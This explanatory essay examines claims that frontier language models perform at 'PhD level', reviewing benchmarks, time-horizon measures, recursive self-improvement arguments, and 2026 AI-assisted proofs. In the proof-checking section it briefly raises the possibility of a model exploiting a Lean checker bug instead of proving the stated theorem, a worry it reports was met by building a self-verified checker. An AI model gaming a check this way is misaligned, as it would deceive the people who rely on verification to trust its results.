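# Does PhD-Level AI Performance Mean Faster AI Progress Soon?

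## The claim that AI models are at PhD level, and what faster progress would mean

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text, computer code and mathematical arguments in reply to written requests. Since 2024, the companies that build them have described the most capable ones, known as frontier models, as working at "PhD level". Frontier models now match or beat people with doctorates on expert tests in many fields, including computer science. AI research is itself a job for people with doctorates in computer science, so AI may soon improve faster than it has so far, but the test scores alone do not establish this. They measure how capable a model is when it is tested, not how quickly later models will improve on it.

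### Where the phrase came from

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that computers might show PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the coming years (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). Murati likened GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. Asked for a date, Murati said "a year and a half, let's say" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*). A columnist for the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), objected that the phrase seemed to mean only a higher score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions.

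That test was GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and three months later OpenAI used it for its own comparison. The company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its new model o1 had beaten them. OpenAI cautioned that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

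Few repeated this caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published the same month, rated AI on a scale that started at elementary school. It put GPT-4 at college or master's level and described the coming PhD level as AI that generates new ideas and "could drive progress". "PhD level" therefore already had two meanings, since OpenAI had measured accuracy on exam questions and Axios was describing original work. Much of the later disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

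In July 2025 Elon Musk called the chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched GPT-5 and said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. PBS reported that at the launch event he widened this to an expert "in anything". Murati had placed GPT-3 and GPT-4 several school years lower, which suggests that both sets of comparisons were impressions rather than measurements. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". According to the headline of Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI now claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across the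 board, has arrived with its model GPT-6 Astra.

### What a person with a doctorate can do

Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, answered the PhD-level claims in 2025 with "I think that's nonsense". Yet Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" and thought AGI possible within four years or sooner. The two remarks need not conflict, because someone can think that companies oversell today's models and still expect the next ones to improve very quickly.

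Claus Wilke, a biologist whose essay FlowingData excerpted, grants that the models have tenacity as long as somebody pays for it, and says that a PhD does not require exceptional intelligence. But Wilke finds that they lack the ability to reason, to reflect on their own thinking, and to build an accurate mental picture of a research topic and correct it over time. Above all, doctoral research happens at the edge of knowledge, where the researcher meets facts that few people have seen or written about.

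In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposes that a system has PhD-level intelligence if it can follow a clearly presented paper or talk on current research in its field. The standard is modelled on the oral exam in many doctoral programmes, where candidates answer questions about a list of papers they have been given. Fortnow tested GPT-5 on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest routes through a network, one showing that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not. The answers, including those about new research directions, were more technical than Fortnow would have liked but would probably have passed. Fortnow added that getting a PhD takes significant original research, which LLMs for the most part had not achieved. One commenter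 wanted the definition to include only systems able to write a thesis under direction.

Fortnow's remark about original research is now out of date. In May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers rated a result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, describes giving the model open questions from a paper on sumsets, the sets of totals made by adding together members of a set of whole numbers. One question was how widely spread a set's numbers must be for the set and its sumset to have given sizes. The best general bound, which rested on work by the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal, grew exponentially with the size of the set. In under two hours, including write-ups, ChatGPT reduced it to a polynomial, which grows far more slowly. Rajagopal judged the proof almost certainly correct and its central idea original,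 the kind he would be proud to have after a week or two of thought. Gowers noted that the result relied heavily on Rajagopal's framework.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a more advanced result, a proof found by its AI that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Many other results relied on this conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve certain logic problems, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called the announcement the week's big news. "PhD-level" is therefore useful only when it means performing a specified task as well as people who hold a doctorate in the field or are working towards one.

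### How a model is made, and what makes the next one better

An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the model predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions or working through hard problems.

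The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the moves that led to good scores more likely. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* attributes o1's more focused and precise reasoning to this technique. OpenAI used it to improve the model's chain of thought, the working that o1 writes out before it answers. Through this training, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones and to switch approaches when one was failing.

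The next step is running the model, which engineers call inference. A model often does better when its operators use more computing power per answer. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI found that the same o1 model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000.

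Better models come mainly from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the calculation used to train models and to run the experiments researchers use to find out what works. Data includes text for pretraining and problems for reinforcement learning. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever the training compute needed for a given capability halves. As a simple gauge, the paper uses the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. The paper adds that a fuller measure would include what models can do as well as loss. Researchers, human or AI, raise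 capability mainly through better algorithms, which is why AI that does research might matter so much for the pace of progress.

### Two measures of capability

Measuring how quickly AI models improve requires a scale that stays useful as they get better. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, soon reaches saturation, when the top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one model from another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single scale of general capability fitted to scores from many benchmarks. Easy tests can therefore inform the ratings of older models and hard tests those of newer ones. A point on the ECI has no everyday meaning, and the scale reflects only the abilities that its benchmarks cover. It is best used to compare two models, or to compare the frontier's gains this year with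 last year's.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes. David Rein of METR explained the procedure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People with reasonable expertise try the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. If nobody has tried a task, METR estimates how long it would take. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced person a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks in 2025, repairing a neural network whose internal tables someone had scrambled, would take an engineer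 about a day. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous five or six years, reaching about two hours by September 2025.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a good objection with Rein. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Tests like GPQA, which Rein helped to write, already track how few people can answer a question, and they fail to capture a lot of what people can do and models cannot. Task length comes closer to measuring how many steps someone must complete without losing track. So a model can be at PhD level on questions but well below it on a week's work. Cunningham and colleagues use both measures and warn that both have flaws.

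### Level, rate and acceleration

Take an imaginary capability scale on which people with doctorates score 145, and three imaginary families of models.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 5, 5, 5 |
| High rate | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Rising rate | 100 | 105 | 115 | 135 | 5, 10, 20 |

Only the high-level family starts past the PhD mark, and it never gains more than 5 points a year. The rising-rate family is the only one whose progress is accelerating, but it is still below the mark after three years. An observer cannot tell from a score of 150 which row comes next.

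When a measure grows by doubling, as the time horizon does, a constant rate means a constant doubling time. If the time horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, and each doubling takes seven months, the rate is steady even though the second doubling adds more hours. Acceleration would mean that the doublings take less and less time.

"AI will speed up AI research" can also mean several things. Suppose models gain 10 points a year. In a one-off speed-up, a new coding assistant lets researchers clear a backlog of experiments, and models gain 15 points that year. The pace then drops back to 10, but later models all arrive six months earlier than they would have. In a lasting speed-up, the assistant makes every future year of research more productive, and the pace might rise to 15 points a year and stay there. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improved model speeds up the making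 of the next, so the yearly gains would keep growing, for example from 10 to 15 to 22.

Cunningham and colleagues define this last case strictly, as one in which AI systems alone are enough to accelerate progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A company that speeds up because it keeps buying more chips does not meet this definition. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term to the older "recursive self-improvement", which some writers use for any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others only for full automation. In their models, even full automation might not set off an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one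 off.

### From PhD scores to faster progress

Written out in full, the inference is a chain:

1. Models score as well as people with doctorates on expert tests.
2. So they can do the work that researchers do.
3. So they can do AI research in particular.
4. More research labour makes AI improve faster.
5. The better models that result do still more of the research, and the process feeds itself.

Someone who believes all of this except the final step should expect either a one-off speed-up or a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and either would be a large change.

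Some doubts about the scores concern the tests themselves, since multiple-choice questions may not capture expertise and models may have met similar questions in training. Wilke, like Fortnow in 2025, does not dispute the scores but denies that they show an ability to do research. The sumset result partly answers this objection, for problems that someone has already posed and whose solutions an expert can check. Gowers is cautious about generalizing further, because combinatorics tends to start from a question and reason back from it, whereas other areas of mathematics start from a set of related ideas and explore where they lead. That exploration takes a sense of which observations are interesting, and Gowers does not know how good LLMs would be at it.

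AI research could be easier or harder for AI than mathematics. Much of it is programming, and Rein points out that developers concentrate on software and that a computer can often check the output. But choosing which experiments are worth running takes what researchers call taste, and nobody can verify a choice of experiment the way they can verify a proof.

Even if AI can do the research, other shortages may still hold progress back. If a laboratory gains a thousand AI researchers but no new chips, they may have to wait to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training as possible bottlenecks, along with data and any parts of the job that still need a person. How much each shortage slows progress depends on how far other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. One objection to the claim that AI progress will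 speed itself up is diminishing returns. Another is that AI might become very good at optimising particular things, such as the speed of a training run, without improving at every kind of discovery that progress needs. Political and regulatory constraints could also slow progress at several points, however good the models are.

A simpler argument does not depend on AI researchers. Models went from the level of Altman's high school student to PhD scores in about five years, METR's time horizon doubled every seven months over a similar period, and trends this regular usually continue for a while. This argument has the advantage of relying on a record instead of a chain of steps, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Extending a steady trend predicts more progress at the same rate, with PhD level as just one point along the way. To infer acceleration, one would have to show that the trend itself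 has been getting faster. The main cause of the trend was rapid growth in computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on that growth too. If a shortage of electricity or capital slows that growth, the trend may also slow, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up the difference.

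## What the PhD-level test scores measure

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat people with doctorates on GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein, whose later work on time horizons appears above, and seven colleagues released the test in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

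An expert in the field wrote each question. A second expert, who had or was working towards a doctorate in the same field, tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted it, with unrestricted access to the web. They spent an average of over half an hour per question and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So "Google-proof" means that a skilled non-expert with a search engine usually fails, even though the necessary facts may well be online.

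The *GPQA Diamond* benchmark page from Vals AI, a testing company, includes a question about two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the two states' energies apart. The shorter a quantum state lasts, the more uncertain its energy is. Here the uncertainty is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option is larger than that. A physicist who remembers this principle can answer in a minute, but someone who doesn't know which principle applies would hardly know what to search for.

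Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Diamond includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear slip, and if no more than one of the three non-experts got it right.

### What the experts scored

People who compare models with PhDs use at least four different figures for the PhDs.

| Score | Who answered | Which questions |
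|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's own checking experts | All the questions collected |
| 74% | The same experts, after allowing for slips they admitted | All the questions collected |
| Just under 70% | PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond |
| About 81% | GPQA's own checking experts | Diamond |

The checking experts agreed with the question's writer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they later described a mistake of their own, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how many questions have an answer that experts accept, but it is too generous as an exam score because other test-takers get no credit for admitting a mistake afterwards.

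The 81% is high because of how the questions were chosen. If two chemists each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly, and an editor keeps only the questions both got right, they score 100% on those questions without knowing any more chemistry. Diamond's rule is looser because it also admits questions that one expert missed through a clear slip, so its experts score 81% instead of 100%.

The experts OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is probably the best guide to how an outside expert would do on GPQA Diamond. A news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* put that score at just under 70%.

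In September 2024, whether the best model had outscored the experts depended on which figure was used for the experts' score. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 77% with one attempt per question, which is above 70% but below 81%. By the end of 2025 the best models scored higher than all four figures, so the choice hardly mattered. The figures still cause confusion, though. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, although that figure is for the wider set.

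### From 39% to the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Raw scores understate the improvement because blind guessing earns 25% on average. If a test-taker can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 could answer about 19% of the questions without guessing, OpenAI's PhDs could answer about 60%, and a model scoring 95% can answer about 93%.

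As of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's list with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. The third-place model was less than two questions behind. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. Artificial Analysis has since listed 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

Scores may not be able to rise much above that. The experts who check the questions sometimes agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, so some of Diamond's questions probably contain mistakes. If seven of the 198 were faulty, for example, a model that answered every sound question correctly and missed those seven would score 96.5%. It could score higher only by choosing answers that the questions' writers mistakenly thought were correct, which has little to do with science.

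GPQA is no longer useful for judging the pace of progress because top scores are close to the maximum. They rose by about 26 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and by only about four points in the year after. The smaller gain is not evidence of a slowdown, since even a model twice as good at science as GPT-6 Astra could score only a few points higher. The earlier, faster rise was not evidence of acceleration either. Scores on a test with a fixed maximum usually rise fastest while the questions are about as hard as the models can manage, then flatten even if ability keeps rising steadily. A harder test, or a scale like the ECI, is a better guide to the pace.

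A saturated test still provides some information about a model's level. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking, argues that even a test on which models score 100% the day it appears is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Most benchmarks now saturate within months, and Burnham considers GPQA a success because it lasted about two years. He is also fairly sure that models with high GPQA scores do well on other questions of the same kind, which is a much smaller claim than saying they can do all of PhD-level science.

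### Two harder tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* is meant to be a test that lasts longer. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects and came from nearly 1,000 contributors. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer.

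The organisers chose questions that models got wrong. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on several leading models at the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, who selected the final set.

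This procedure ensured that models would score badly at first, as the organisers acknowledge, and o1 got only 8%. It also made early score gains overstate how much the models had improved. A new model with the same overall ability as o1 but different weaknesses would have scored higher, because nobody had removed the questions it could answer.

Still, the climb since then is too large for this to explain most of it. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a top score of 48.4% in February 2026, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of today's Fable 5.2, at 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images.

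According to Live Science, human experts score around 90% in their own fields, so models that are far past the experts on GPQA still trail them on this exam. But that figure is hard to reconcile with an audit by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Students from leading American universities solved samples of the questions in full, and the organisers estimated from the results that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. If that is right, the practical ceiling may be closer to 85% than to 100%. Seven models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on *HLE-Verified*, a corrected version of the exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

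The exam excludes open-ended questions, and its organisers warn that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". OpenAI's FrontierScience, from December 2025, comes closer to testing research. It has an Olympiad part and a Research part, both covering physics, chemistry and biology. Former international science olympiad medallists and coaches wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers that a computer can check. Doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote the 60 Research tasks, each meant to resemble work that a scientist might encounter during a project.

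One Research task is to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule changes its electrons, colour and reactivity, and how a chemist would make the altered version. A grader marks the essay out of ten against a list of specific points. One of these points is for explaining how the choice of potassium, caesium or sodium ions affects the product of the synthesis, and a vague mention earns half a point.

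OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, its best model at the time, got 77% of the Olympiad questions right but only 25% of the Research tasks. Part of the gap comes from the marking rule, since a Research task counts as correct only if it earns at least seven points, and a model that always earned six would score zero. But OpenAI also found errors of logic and calculation in the transcripts, as well as gaps in specialist knowledge. These scores are a year old, and OpenAI has newer models. OpenAI published no human scores for comparison, so neither figure shows whether GPT-5.2 was above or below PhD level.

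### The tests for computer science

GPQA and FrontierScience contain no computer science questions. This is a serious gap when judging whether AI can speed up AI research, because a chemistry score is at best indirect evidence of how well an AI can design and train models.

About a tenth of *Humanity's Last Exam*, some 250 questions, covers computer science and AI. In one, the test-taker must identify for which kinds of network a random process moving around it ends up equally likely to be in any of its possible states. The question suits a theory exam, but answering it is quite different from the daily work of building a language model.

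Most of the other evidence comes from programming contests. In 2024, OpenAI placed o1 in the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a site that runs timed contests, and a version with extra programming training in the 93rd. That second version reached only the 49th percentile at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where it had the same limits as the human contestants, ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold.

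By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting gold-medal performance at the same olympiad. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance by Google DeepMind at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the main contest for university teams. These results are impressive, but the human contestants are school pupils at the olympiad and university students at the ICPC. Every problem also has a known solution and an automatic judge.

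Newer tests are closer to a programmer's job. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has 66 complex tasks, some in machine learning, that a model carries out by typing commands. It also runs FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and the test is whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't read, and must write a program that behaves identically.

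Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, said in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the hardest program that models could definitely rebuild was a text converter originally written in about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, but called this guess extremely speculative.

GDPx, a test from November 2026, covers fields including chip design, software engineering and recursive self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. The model with the highest overall score may therefore not be the best at the work that matters most for AI research.

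These results compare models with contestants, project maintainers' standards or estimates of human working time. None compares a model with people who have computer science doctorates on the same questions, as OpenAI did for the natural sciences. This no longer matters much for theoretical computer science, because the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence than any exam. For the experimental side of the field, which includes most AI research, "PhD level" is still an extrapolation from contests and coding tasks.

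### Leaks, faults and lucky guesses

Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* notes that the GPQA questions are available on Hugging Face, a public site for datasets, and as a password-protected download. The questions may therefore be in a model's training data, in which case its score partly measures memory. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) adds that developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, much as a student crams for an exam.

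Epoch AI tested whether companies exaggerate their models' scores by rerunning GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers. The companies' figures were on average less than a percentage point higher than Epoch AI's, and no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 67% in Epoch AI's test against a claimed 69.8%. This is good evidence that companies report their GPQA scores honestly, although the test could not have detected an exaggeration of a point or two. It also could not show whether the answers had leaked, because a model that had memorised them would do just as well in Epoch AI's test.

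The uneven gains across subjects are a better reply to the worry about leaks. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's figures for single attempts rose from 60% to 93% in physics, from 40% to 65% in chemistry, and only from 62% to 69% in biology. Leaked answers would probably have helped about equally in all three subjects. Training in step-by-step reasoning should help most where there is something to calculate, which roughly matches these gains. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, from From the New World, argues that the test measures information retrieval. The same figures count against that view, though it may be closer to the truth for biology.

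Makers of later tests have tried to prevent the problem. According to Scale Labs, the organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* use a private set of questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. OpenAI released 160 of its more than 700 FrontierScience questions and kept the rest private for the same purpose.

Faulty questions are common in hard tests because few people can check them. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main part of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose after the corrections, as they did with *HLE-Verified*, and the ranking of models stayed much the same. Such errors therefore mostly make models look worse than they are. They barely weaken the claim that models are at PhD level, but they could make progress appear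 to stall once models can answer all the valid questions.

The multiple-choice format has the opposite effect. A candidate can eliminate options or use them as a hint about the method. In the question about quantum states, someone who knew only that a bigger gap is easier to see could pick the largest number and be right. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found that models did better on the multiple-choice questions in their exam than on those requiring an exact answer. FrontierScience avoids this problem, but it relies on another model, GPT-5, to mark the essays.

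The usual comparison between a model and a specialist also ignores breadth. GPQA's highly skilled non-experts scored 34% outside their own fields. A model that scores 95% across biology, physics and chemistry has a breadth that no individual can match. This could be valuable in research that borrows ideas from several fields. But a laboratory that wants a better training method mainly needs depth in one field, and an average score across three sciences is a poor guide to that.

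GPQA questions are also shorter than research problems. Each one takes about a paragraph and has a known answer, while a research project may involve hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Kelly and colleagues tested how consistent models are on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on closely related versions of a task.

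A model that got each step of a project right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten steps without a mistake about two-thirds of the time. Models that check their own work can do better, so this calculation is only a reason not to read a 96% exam score as 96% of a researcher's ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

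## From answering expert questions to doing research

The writer of an exam question has already done much of the research by picking a problem, making sure it has an answer and deciding how to mark it. Researchers must choose the problem themselves, plan how to solve it, carry out the plan, check the result and judge whether it matters. Expert tests mostly measure the ability to carry out a plan, usually on tasks that take minutes. AI models are now much better at some of these steps than at others, and their best work so far is in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

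### Two long-standing problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Engineers can rewrite many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography in this form, according to a China Science Daily report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

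With *n* switches there are 2^*n* settings. Ten switches give about a thousand, and a few hundred give more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, and the best one known in August 2026 took roughly 1.307^*n* steps, according to the problem list entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 switches, that is about 400 billion steps instead of a 1 followed by 30 zeros, but the number of steps still doubles with every two or three switches added.

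In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that growth of this kind is unavoidable. They proposed that, for some number *c* greater than 1, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about *c*^*n* steps on the hardest puzzles. To refute this, someone has to beat *c*^*n* for every *c* greater than 1. A method that takes 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps would do this, because its exponent grows more slowly than *n*. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation found by their own models on 26 October 2026.

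The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ... Bernhard Riemann studied this function for complex numbers *s*, including those for which a different formula has to replace the sum. The hypothesis is that wherever the function is zero, *s* is either a negative even number or has a real part of one half.

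Those zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the formula's error cannot grow much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to, which is 1,000 for a million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalized version about related functions.

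Both results go well beyond an ordinary doctorate. A doctoral student usually gets a problem that a supervisor expects can be solved within a few years, and the thesis passes if it adds something new and sound. ChatGPT's sumset result, which Gowers rated as a reasonable chapter of a thesis, meets that standard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been open for 27 years and the Riemann hypothesis for 167, and many of the best people in the field had worked on them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by the journalist Kai Williams (2026), reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or that someone must connect two separate areas. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

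### How much people steered

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's system also seems to need little direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

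The Riemann proof took months of work by an expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes setting the direction. The plan was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and Alpöge found where the same combination might work in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

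Claude helped decide how to attack the problem, as well as doing calculations. Decades ago, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a similar theorem in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His argument uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating the effect with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Studying primes up to a size *X* would take a chain of about √*X* links. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

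Henry Yuen, a theorist whose open question OpenAI's system answered, gives an outsider's view of the same skill. The question concerns games for two players who cannot talk to each other but share entangled quantum particles. If they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy should fall quickly as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether the fall is exponential. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct and says that it starts where the 2016 paper left off, then gets past the limits of that paper's strategy, which would delight a supervisor if a student did it.

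None of these examples shows much about choosing a problem. Mathematicians decided long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and they have written hundreds of papers on what would follow if it were true. Most researchers start without a precise question or a guarantee that the answer will matter, both of which a famous conjecture provides.

### How mathematicians checked the proofs

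The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that checking the proof in Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

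A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of standard mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools then confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the argument.

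Several checkers are needed because any one of them might contain a bug. During 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no model try this unless someone told it to. He still built a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. An independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

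OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of its refutation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider finds that the Lean theorem states the intended result correctly, but for a slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's paper. The slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

Understanding these proofs takes longer than checking them. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside effort to understand its result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, OpenAI neither paid them nor asked for confidentiality, and Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. The group prepared a clearer version before the release, and Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Riemann proof is harder to understand. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems,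 but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

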